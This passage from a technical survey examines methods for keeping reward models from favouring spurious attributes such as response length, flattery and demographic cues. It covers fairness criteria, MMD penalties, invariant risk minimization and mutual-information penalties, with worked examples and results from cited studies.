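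*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extended the result to sufficiency, which applies when selection depends on both the attribute and the input. For example, a bank may have data only on its customers, and their finances and social group affected whether they became customers. The paper also added measurement error, where the attribute affects the recorded label but not the true one, as when police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution. This case calls for independence. To test the theory, Anthis and Veitch introduced each kind of bias into US census data and built a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair. The table gives the gaps between groups; a gap of zero means the predictor satisfies the criterion.

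| Bias in the data | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the input | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the criterion predicted by the theory has a value close to zero. An auditor who applied either of the other two would have faulted a predictor that was fair by construction.

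### Why the criterion is necessary but not sufficient

The converse of the theorem does not hold. A predictor can satisfy the criterion without being invariant, because changes to individual scores can cancel out across a group, as in the earlier example of z and u. Veitch and colleagues add that the training data may lack some values of the attribute, or the causal diagram may omit a common cause of the attribute and the text.

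Anthis and Veitch claim an equivalence, but only by assuming faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly. This assumption is reasonable for effects that nobody arranged. It is less reasonable when a model is trained with a penalty on group differences, because training can reduce the penalty by making effects cancel.

Fawkes and Evans prove a stricter result for variables with finitely many values. In almost all causal models of this kind, the only invariant functions are those that use no input the attribute affects. If the attribute affects every input, only a constant score is invariant. This restriction is not a serious problem when the attribute is a compliment at the start of an answer, but it may be when the attribute is the writer's sex or first language, which could influence every sentence.

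### Maximum mean discrepancy

Veitch and colleagues push a predictor towards the right criterion by adding a penalty to the training loss, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. Comparing average scores would be simpler, but would miss cases like the earlier reward that takes 0.6 points off every long response. MMD compares the two groups' averages for each function in a large family of functions of the score, and takes the largest gap. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

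In practice the computation uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, which is near 1 for two close scores and near 0 for two distant ones. For scores a and a′ from one group and b and b′ from the other,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b).

If scores resemble others in their own group more than they resemble scores in the other group, the result is positive.

The penalty for independence compares all items that have the attribute with all items that lack it. The penalty for separation makes this comparison separately among positively labeled items and negatively labeled items, then adds the two results.

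Imposing the wrong criterion can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the attribute matches the label in 80% of items, and both labels are equally common. A classifier that predicts every label correctly satisfies separation. To satisfy independence, it would have to accept the same share of both groups, although 80% of one group and 20% of the other should be accepted. This would limit its accuracy to 70%.

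Veitch and colleagues saw this kind of loss with Amazon reviews, where the label was a high or low star rating. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" and made the suffix correlate with the rating. After training, they swapped the suffixes and counted how many predictions changed. Separation is the right criterion here because the opinion caused the text. Its penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The independence penalty reduced the share only to 2.8%, and accuracy was then very low. In a test with real sentiment words, where the label was the product's category, the independence penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

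When the label was helpfulness, which the text caused, the independence penalty worked better. Veitch and colleagues tested their models on data in which sentiment and helpfulness were correlated in the opposite direction from the training data. A model without a penalty did worse than chance when the reversal was strongest, while models with the independence penalty performed best.

### Where preference data fit

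Preference data seem to fit the causal direction, since a labeller reads two responses and then chooses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the labeller's choice as its outcome. For data in the causal direction with no selection, the theorem requires independence.

In some comparison data, though, the label causes the text. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of legal work, contains answers that a language model wrote at three intended levels of quality. If the label is the intended level, it caused the text, and separation is the right criterion. Practising lawyers then compared the same answers, and their choices are labels that the text caused. The right criterion for the same set of responses can therefore depend on which labels the reward model learns from.

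Filtering can also change which case applies. Suppose a developer deletes some of the pairs in which the labeller chose the shorter response, suspecting that those labellers were careless. Whether a pair remains now depends on both the choice and the lengths, so the data are subject to selection.

Confounding can arise when users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. To test how much this can matter, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful behaviour, with labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. When labellers who cared about helpfulness saw only the requests for help, and labellers who cared about harmlessness saw only the provocations,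 none of three reward models could reliably predict what either group would choose on the other's prompts. Accuracy was just below 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

Cheerful labellers, like the book buyers, are less of a problem in pairwise comparisons, because even someone who likes everything has to choose one response. They remain a problem for thumbs-up ratings of single responses.

### When labellers really do like length

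Length may help cause a good label rather than just accompany it, because labellers may prefer long answers for their length or for the detail it allows. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences may not be independent of length, since people often favour thorough explanations and sometimes ask for a long answer. Preferences may also depend on flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people and reward models leaned towards agreeable answers to a similar degree.

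In these cases the attribute is a cause of the label, so their correlation is not purely spurious. A longer answer has room for more detail, but two answers of the same length can differ in the detail they include, and this detail affects the labeller's choice. An invariant reward model cannot use it, even if it would help predict labellers' choices in every dataset. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant predictor is then not guaranteed to be the most robust.

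A small example shows what happens to the three criteria. Half of all responses are good and half are long. A labeller approves 90% of responses that are both good and long, 50% of those that are only good or only long, and 10% of those that are neither. The reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, so it ignores length. Each cell gives the figure for long responses first, then for short ones.

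| | Length unrelated to quality | Length matches quality 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (independence) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Average score if approved (separation) | 0.64, 0.83 | 0.88, 0.56 |
| Approval rate of good responses (sufficiency) | 90%, 50% | 90%, 50% |

When length is unrelated to quality, the reward that ignores length satisfies independence, as the theorem implies. It violates separation because a short response needs quality to win approval, while a long one can win it by length. A separation penalty would therefore push the reward model away from that reward.

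When length and quality are correlated, the same reward violates all three criteria. The theorem does not cover this situation, which Veitch and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. They assume that the part of the text the attribute does not affect is also statistically independent of the attribute. If the two have a common cause, the penalty discards more information than it should.

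Good answers and long answers probably have common causes, such as a capable model or a question that needs a full explanation. In *JudgmentBench*, the longer answer had the higher intended quality in 99.3% of pairs, so its data can hardly distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of such correlations by training reward models on datasets in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on data similar to the training data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where the two were negatively correlated. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which they drew their examples.

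If labellers prefer longer responses, making a reward model ignore length means overruling them. Lamparth and colleagues cite results by Bu and colleagues on two methods: balancing the lengths in the training data, and giving the reward model a separate output that captures the effect of length. Both methods weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall agreement with labellers and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer response.

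A developer may still have good reason to overrule labellers, for instance if they skimmed the answers and took length as a sign of care. Overruling them treats their preference for length as what Anthis and Veitch call measurement error. In their census experiment with this kind of error, the counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased labels (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the correct labels (82.0% against 80.3%). A developer cannot tell from the preference data alone whether a preference for length is an error, since a user who asked for a detailed answer and chose the longer one has made no mistake.

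### The causal reward model

Wang and colleagues applied the MMD penalty to reward models and called the result a causal reward model. Their causal diagram represents biased labellers with an arrow from the attribute directly to the label, and they derive independence from this diagram. The "unconditional" version of their method penalises differences in reward between all responses with the attribute and all responses without it. For length, they sort responses into 10 to 30 bins and compare every pair of bins.

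The "conditional" version makes the same comparison separately among chosen and among rejected responses, which is a separation penalty. Wang and colleagues give a practical reason for it: developers mostly care about a model's ability to produce the chosen responses. The calculation above illustrates why it is the wrong penalty under their own diagram, but they built some of their datasets in ways that the diagram does not describe.

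The clearest case is their sycophancy dataset, described earlier, in which "Yes, you are right." opens 80% of the chosen responses. They trained a policy on each reward model, sampled 50 responses per test prompt and looked for the phrase:

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional | 62.64% |
| Conditional | 19.78% |

The theorem explains why the conditional version did best. The researchers added the phrase with a probability that depended only on the label, so chance alone determined which of the chosen responses had it, and which of the rejected ones. A perfect reward therefore satisfies separation but violates independence, as the reward for quality alone did in the earlier example.

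The unconditional penalty discourages rewarding correctness as well as rewarding the phrase. If a reward gives *a* points for a correct answer and *b* points for the phrase, it satisfies independence in this dataset only when *a* and *b* are both zero. A developer has to keep the penalty weak enough for the reward model to learn anything, which leaves some of the preference for the phrase. The conditional penalty can be as strong as necessary, because the perfect reward incurs none of it.

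It is less clear whether the conditional reward model ignores the phrase. The paper describes its measure both as the share of prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase and as the share where at least one does. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, the reported 19.78% would imply a chance of about 97% under the first description and about 0.4% under the second. A reward model that ignored the phrase would leave its frequency roughly where it was before this stage of training. That was perhaps near 80%, since the starting policy had learned from the chosen responses. So the reward model may still favour the phrase if the first description is correct, or may now penalise it if the second is.

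The next experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. Wang and colleagues filtered each dataset so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. The opinion shaped the text and the filter depended on the label, so under the theorem, the criterion to impose is again separation. The table averages the results for the three concepts in each dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much the concept sways the model's answer, ideally zero.

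| | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Yelp: bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB: accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| IMDB: bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon: accuracy | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| Amazon: bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional version had the lowest average bias on all three datasets and the highest accuracy on two, but on IMDB its accuracy was 16 points below that of the ordinary reward model. A classifier that is close to guessing can hardly show much bias, so the low bias on IMDB means little. The penalty may have been too strong. Veitch and colleagues found in one of their own experiments that an excessive conditional penalty made a model give the same answer to every input.

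For discrimination, Wang and colleagues used about 35,000 conversations that mention age, sex or race, with preferences from people who had read the responses, so the text did cause the label. They then asked the trained policies to make decisions about people and estimated how strongly demographic attributes affected the answers. The average effect was smallest with the unconditional version (0.058), compared with 0.084 for the conditional version and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model, which agrees with the theorem. But when only a name suggested a person's race, the conditional version had a smaller effect than the unconditional one (0.181 against 0.213). The paper gives no error margins for any of these figures.

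On length, policies trained with either version won more comparisons against the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty. Wang and colleagues also report that stronger MMD penalties led the reward model to rank shorter responses higher, which they take as a sign of reduced bias, but a reward model biased against length would also rank them higher. The MMD penalty also acts on raw rewards, so training can reduce it by lowering all the scores for prompts that tend to get long answers.

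Later work doesn't always distinguish the two criteria. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, cite Veitch and colleagues for the requirement that the reward be independent of irrelevant attributes, without asking how the labels arose. But their test for length bias compares average rewards across lengths among chosen responses only. This is a test of separation, and a reward model could pass it while violating the independence they aim for.

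## What does invariant risk minimization ask for, and does it work on preference data?

The MMD penalty requires the developer to name an attribute and know its value for every response, so a developer who has not thought of flattery cannot use the penalty against it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) works without a list of attributes, but it requires training data from several environments, meaning data sources or collection conditions between which correlations may differ.

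*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with photographs of cows. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass varies by place but the look of a cow does not, so a classifier should rely on the look of the cow. The usual practice of shuffling all the data together discards the evidence that the link with grass varies.

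### One predictor for every environment

IRM treats a model as two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a predictor w turns the features into a prediction. Writing Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all predictors w̄, in every environment e.

The second condition rules out features that would call for different predictors in different environments. It also makes the problem hard to solve, because every environment adds a minimisation inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

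minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ].

Changing w scales all the model's outputs up or down. If either change would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there, and the penalty is positive.

For a reward model, the output is D, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and the slope is the average of −D · (1 − σ(D)). This formula depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount can reduce the MMD penalty but not the IRM penalty.

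The earlier example, with a cue c that is right 90% of the time and a length l, illustrates the penalty. Suppose the pairs come in equal numbers from two sources. Length matches quality in 80% of responses in the first source and in 60% in the second. The reward that minimises the loss is 4.39c + 2.77l in the first source and 4.39c + 0.81l in the second. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives a compromise, 4.39c + 1.61l. The table compares this reward's accuracy with that of a reward that uses only the cue.

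| | r = 4.39c + 1.61l | r = 4.39c |
|---|---|---|
| First source (length matches quality 80% of the time) | 95% | 90% |
| Second source (60%) | 92% | 90% |
| New source (20%) | 85% | 90% |

Scaling up the compromise reward would lower the loss in the first source (slope −0.015), and scaling it down would lower the loss in the second (slope +0.015). Both slopes are zero for the cue-only reward, so its penalty is zero. The penalty uses the squared slopes, which are tiny for the compromise reward, so λ has to exceed about 145 before the cue-only reward has the lower total objective.

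Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a similar problem with images, Colored MNIST. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so even a perfect digit reader would score only 75%. The colour of the digit agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) reports test accuracy of 13.8% for ordinary training and 65.5% for IRM.

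### Sufficiency with the environment as the attribute

With the Bradley–Terry loss, the best prediction from a set of features is the average label among items with those features. One predictor can be best everywhere only if this average does not depend on the environment:

E[Y | Φ = h, e₁] = E[Y | Φ = h, e₂] for every feature value h that occurs in both.

When the label is yes or no, its average determines its whole distribution, so the condition requires that the label not depend on the environment among items with the same score. This is the fairness criterion called sufficiency, with the environment in place of the attribute. Creager and colleagues note this equivalence in a table that matches methods for handling new environments to fairness criteria. They also show that, with two classes and a fixed model, the division of the data into environments that maximizes a softened form of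 the practical penalty also maximizes the violation of sufficiency.

A zero penalty still does not guarantee sufficiency, because the penalty measures only one slope per environment. A reward model that is overconfident about large leads and underconfident about small ones can have a slope of zero.

Because of the link to sufficiency, a developer also should not use length itself as the environment. Sufficiency with respect to length allows a penalty on long responses, as in the reward q − 0.6l. To remove the reward's dependence on length with IRM, a developer needs sources that differ in how length relates to the label.

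If length matched quality in 80% of responses in both sources, the reward 4.39c + 2.77l would be optimal in both, and IRM would keep it. IRM would also keep a reward for flattery if labellers in every source enjoyed it equally. In preference data the label is the labeller's choice, so if an attribute sways all labellers to the same degree, IRM cannot distinguish it from quality.

### Too few environments

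*Invariant Risk Minimization* contains a guarantee for linear models, but the number of environments it requires grows with the number of input dimensions. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) considers a setting where some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, the environmental features, relate to it differently in each. The paper proves that, in the linear case, IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the best solution to IRM's optimization problem uses environmental features.

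Adding one attribute to the example is enough to cause this failure. Suppose list formatting, f, matches quality in 60% of responses in the first source and in 80% in the second, the reverse of length. Neither attribute has a stable relation to quality, but the sum l + f does. In both sources one attribute is an 80% clue and the other a 60% clue, and the sum does not record which is which. The reward

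r = 4.39c + 1.79(l + f)

is optimal in both sources among rewards based on the cue and the sum. It satisfies IRM's condition exactly and ranks 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 90% for the cue alone, so IRM prefers it. In a new source where both correlations are reversed, its accuracy falls to 85%. A third training source in which both attributes matched quality 80% of the time would expose this particular combination. But text has far more attributes than any preference dataset has sources.

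Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the invariance condition and make fewer training errors than the ideal predictor when there are too few environments and those features are informative enough.

More environments may not help a nonlinear model. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on inputs unlike that data. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so IRM scores it almost the same as the ideal predictor. If a new environment reverses the correlations seen in training strongly enough, the predictor is almost always wrong. The theorem proves that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training finds them. The result is still worrying for reward models, because a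 policy in training may produce responses unlike any in the preference data.

### When ordinary training does as well

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data the two methods need and found that the result depends on how the labels arise. If the environments differ only in which inputs they contain, and the chance of each label given the full input is the same everywhere, the two methods converge on the same predictor and need similar amounts of data.

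If a hidden common cause links some features to the label, or the label causes some features, ordinary training produces a biased predictor however much data it gets. IRM comes close to the right predictor in the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study. This guarantee again requires on the order of nᵖ environments for n input dimensions and polynomials of degree p.

Many preference datasets may belong to the first case. If labellers in every source respond to the text in the same way, and the reward model can represent everything they respond to, IRM has no advantage given enough data. The example with the cue belongs to the second case because the label is true quality and the cue is an imperfect sign of it. The confounded data that arise when users write their own prompts also belong to the second case.

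### Attempts at repair

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests of IRM on text and reports mixed results. IRM showed no consistent advantage on a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. In a study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

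Grunenwald and colleagues followed the second approach, adding a misleading clue to three text-classification datasets in three ways: as an effect of the label, through a hidden common cause, and by selecting examples. For instance, an inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training on the test data in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training.

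The method also worked on a correlation that the researchers had not inserted. They trained classifiers on biographies to distinguish professions such as physician and nurse. The person's sex matched the stereotype in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. The method raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%.

A stronger penalty can reduce accuracy. In film reviews with actors' names added as clues to the sentiment, a model trained the ordinary way correctly classified 87.0% of reviews when the name agreed with the sentiment and 57.4% when it conflicted. IRM with λ = 100 narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

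These successes are compatible with the theorems, because each experiment had the favourable setup of one main misleading clue and two environments chosen to reveal it. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model and left fully trained models to future work. Developers usually train the whole reward model, which gives it more ways to satisfy the penalty without ignoring the clue.

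Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, instead change the condition itself. They require the features' covariance with the label and the features' own second moments to be equal in all training environments. They prove that the resulting predictor also works in unseen environments, provided that any set of features that is unstable anywhere is already unstable in the training environments. This assumption excludes cases like l + f, and their efficient algorithm is for linear models, so the problem that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified remains open for a reward model built on a large language model.

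### What could serve as an environment?

A random split of a preference dataset is useless for IRM because both halves have the same correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can be worse, since it may create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation IRM is meant to find. The choice of split therefore affects which correlations a reward model learns to discard.

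When annotator pools are the environments, IRM discards whatever the pools disagree about. If medical experts like jargon and other labellers don't, IRM discards the preference for jargon. It keeps anything that every pool likes, including flattery. It also discards legitimate differences in taste. In an earlier example, 90% of women and 50% of men preferred the first of two answers. For this pair alone, the penalty is zero for both sexes only if the reward model scores the two answers equally, even though neither group prefers the second.

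Task domains differ in how length relates to preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of summaries, which should be more concise than creative writing. A reward model that used length alone would have to discard it to be invariant. One that also used the prompt could instead learn how close an answer is to the length the task calls for, and this feature may well have a stable relation to preference. Training on several domains could thus lead a reward model to use length properly, if its representation can capture this feature.

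Successive policies look like the most promising choice of environments, though this rests on argument and not on experiment. Suppose a developer collects new comparisons after each round of training. If an early reward model favoured long answers, later policies will pad their answers, and length will become a weaker sign of quality. The relation between an exploited attribute and the label therefore changes between rounds, so IRM would discard the attribute. For this to work, labellers must apply the same standards in every round. The rounds must also share some feature values, because IRM's condition compares only values that occur in more than one environment.

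### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Creager and colleagues developed a method for data that aren't already divided into environments. It trains an ordinary model, splits the examples into two groups that maximize the IRM penalty for that model, and then trains a new model using the groups as environments. If the first model relies entirely on a spurious attribute, this split puts the examples where the attribute agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. For a reward model that relied on length, one group would contain the pairs where labellers chose the longer response, and the other would contain the pairs where they chose the shorter one.

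On Colored MNIST, the inferred environments gave 68.4% accuracy, slightly more than the original environments did. On a dataset of online comments, a simple version of the method separated the comments the first model classified correctly from those it got wrong. Creager and colleagues then trained for the worst-performing group instead of using the IRM penalty, and the lowest accuracy on any identity group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

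The method works only if the first model relies on the unstable attribute. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels in Colored MNIST, ordinary training learned the shape of the digits rather than their colour, and the method failed. It could fail in the same way with a reward model that already judges mostly by quality. The pairs that model gets wrong will include many labelling errors, so dividing the data by which pairs it gets wrong will make quality look like the unstable attribute.

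### Tests on rewards

No published experiment appears to train a language-model reward model with the IRM penalty. The closest work either applies a related penalty to the policy or requires the reward model to satisfy a different kind of invariance.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, apply a penalty when training the policy. Their method splits the training examples into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, then trains the policy to raise the overall reward and reduce that difference. It aims for equal average reward rather than sufficiency. Part of the difference may come only from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards.

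Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* that equalising performance can also make a model worse. They want a model to respond to a harmful request in the same way however the user words it, so they treat the wordings as environments. A penalty on the variance of the loss across wordings can shrink the gap by lowering performance where the model does well. To prevent this, they use versions with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions, as an anchor that the penalty cannot move, and pull only the open-ended versions towards it. They report a gain of 12.71% in accuracy across groups of related prompts. This method also trains the policy, but equalising a reward model's accuracy across sources would carry the same risk.

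*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model on labelled pairs from one domain while making its internal representations of that domain indistinguishable from those of a second, unlabelled domain. This requires the representation to be independent of the environment, which is different from what IRM requires. Arjovsky and colleagues reject such independence as a general solution because the features that matter may be distributed differently in different environments. For example, if the second domain contained better answers, matching the representations would remove information about quality.

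The closest test of the IRM penalty on a learned reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat each expert demonstrator as an environment. They assume that the demonstrators all pursue the same goal but have their own habits, which the reward should not depend on.

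In the simplest version of the method, a reward defines a distribution over courses of action, and the penalty for expert e is

‖ average features in e's demonstrations − average features under the reward's distribution ‖².

The second average is the same for every expert, so the penalty can be zero for all of them only if their demonstrations have the same average features. In this form, the penalty pushes the features towards independence from the demonstrator, at least on average, and not just towards sufficiency.

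Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried the penalty on a grid where three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, with very unequal numbers of demonstrations. Ordinary training overfitted the demonstrations, while the reward learned with the penalty took the different routes into account. They then learned rewards for five simulated walking robots and trained new policies on those rewards after changing physical properties such as body mass. As the changes to body mass grew, the penalty improved performance for three of the robots over much of the range and did not hurt the other two.

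The robot results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best penalty weights separately for each robot. The demonstrators also differed only because the researchers had added random noise to the actions of trained policies. Annotators who share a taste for confident or flattering answers would be a harder test, because comparing them with each other would not show that the taste should be discarded.

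## Can mutual-information penalties remove a variable from a reward model?

Invariant risk minimization needs data from several sources. A mutual-information penalty needs only one dataset. Like the MMD penalty, it acts on the statistical relation between an attribute and what the model computes. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

I(X; Y) = average of log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ].

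The ratio compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. The average is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit.

Ordinary (Pearson) correlation would be easier to compute, but it detects only linear relations. The table shows several measures for the three rewards from the earlier example, where length matches quality in 80% of responses.

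| | r = q | r = q − 0.6l | r = 1 if q = l, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information with length (bits) | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, among responses of equal quality | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Effect of lengthening alone | 0 | −0.6 | +1 or −1 |

The reward q − 0.6l has no correlation with length, but its mutual information with length is above zero because the length of every response can be determined from its score. However, mutual information is zero for the last reward, even though that reward changes whenever the length does, and above zero for the reward that ignores length. Zero mutual information with length is equivalent to the independence criterion. Of the three statistical measures, only the one in the third row, which corresponds to separation, is zero for the reward that ignores length and above zero for the other two.

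### Compressing everything

Researchers have used mutual information in reward models for two purposes. An information bottleneck compresses the model's representation of the text, keeping what helps predict the labeller's choice. A targeted penalty removes information about one attribute the developer named.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, introduced a bottleneck for reward models. Let X be the text of the two responses, Y the labeller's choice, and S the representation from which the model computes the rewards. The objective is to

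maximise I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

The second term is the information in S about the text beyond what the choice already reveals. Nobody can compute either term exactly for real text, so InfoRM uses substitutes. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss stands in for the first. For the second, the model turns each response into a short list of numbers, at most 128 of them, and adds random noise to each. If a number has mean μ and standard deviation σ, training adds the cost

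½ · ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ),

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A number with those values for every response carries no information. To pass a feature on reliably, the model has to move the means apart or reduce the noise, and both raise the cost.

This objective has no term for length and does not distinguish spurious attributes from genuine ones. In the earlier example, the reward model cannot observe quality but has a cue that is right 90% of the time. The cues for both responses carry 0.74 bits about which response is better, and their lengths add 0.11 bits. An exact record of both lengths takes 1.44 bits, so the objective favors keeping one if β is below about 0.07. A rough record can be worth keeping at a slightly higher β. Miao and colleagues chose β from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and at the two smaller values the bottleneck in this example would keep length. A larger β would discard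 length, but only because it is a weak predictor, so a weak sign of real quality would be discarded too.

InfoRM generalised somewhat better than an ordinary reward model. On test pairs about helpfulness that resembled the training data, the two were practically equal (73.7% and 73.6%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, InfoRM scored 46.9% and the ordinary model 40.6%. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) kept the objective and tested it on four language models. Policies trained on InfoRM usually beat policies trained on other reward models, as judged by GPT-4. Among the exceptions was a Qwen policy trained on an ordinary reward model with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which won 37.8% of its comparisons with the InfoRM policy on prompts that test harmlessness and lost 29.7%.

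The 2024 paper's evidence on length is that policies trained on InfoRM write much shorter answers than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but a reward that penalised length would have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, trained a mathematics policy on InfoRM with its recommended settings, the policy's average accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. It often wrote truncated solutions with no final answer.

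### DIR: a penalty on one named attribute

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, proposed a targeted penalty called DIR. The developer chooses an attribute b, for instance which of the two responses is longer, and the objective is to

maximise I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; b).

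Training should raise the first term, so maximising a lower bound on it is enough. DIR's bound equals a constant minus the Bradley–Terry loss, so maximising it is ordinary reward-model training. Therefore, only the second term can protect against bias.

The second term should go down, which calls for an upper bound. The model computes its preference from its last hidden states H, and a computation cannot add information about b that its input lacks. The information in the preference is therefore at most I(H; b). To estimate that quantity, DIR trains an auxiliary classifier q to predict b from H, and calculates

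CLUB = average of log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ),

where i and j range over the pairs in a batch. CLUB stands for "contrastive log-ratio upper bound". The first average uses each pair's own answer to the question "which response is longer?", and the second combines the hidden states of one pair with the answers of all the pairs in the batch. If H carries no information about length, swapping the answers makes no difference and CLUB is zero. Suppose instead that both answers are equally common, and that H allows a prediction that is right 80% of the time. A classifier that reports exactly this confidence gives a CLUB of 0.60 bits, while the true information is 0.28 bits.

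Li and colleagues found that predicting the exact number of tokens from H was too hard, which is why b records only which response is longer. The classifier is a small two-layer network, and its input is the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. Each batch involves two kinds of update. With the reward model held fixed, the classifier learns to predict b better. Then, with the classifier held fixed, the reward model changes to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times CLUB. (The paper prints the penalty with its sign reversed, which would increase the information instead.)

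The objective requires a form of separation, although it looks like a demand for independence. As with FARO, this is due to the order of the responses. DIR stores the chosen response first, so b records whether the labeller chose the longer response. If H carries no information about b, the chosen response's lead has the same distribution whether it is the longer or the shorter one. This helps a developer whose labellers judge by quality, because the penalty then permits a reward that depends only on quality, even if good answers are usually long.

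### What the correlation with length shows

Li and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 pairs and measured the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. The correlation was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. They conclude that the ordinary model had learned to favour length even though the chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average. Prompt and chosen response together averaged 623 tokens, and prompt and rejected response averaged 707.

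Neither the original correlation of 0.533 nor the remaining 0.468 is necessarily bias. In the first table, the reward that equals quality has a correlation of 0.6 with length. A reward of the form q − cl with a correlation of 0.468 would wrongly take 0.18 points off every long response. The arbitrary constants in different prompts' rewards can also raise or lower a correlation computed across the whole benchmark.

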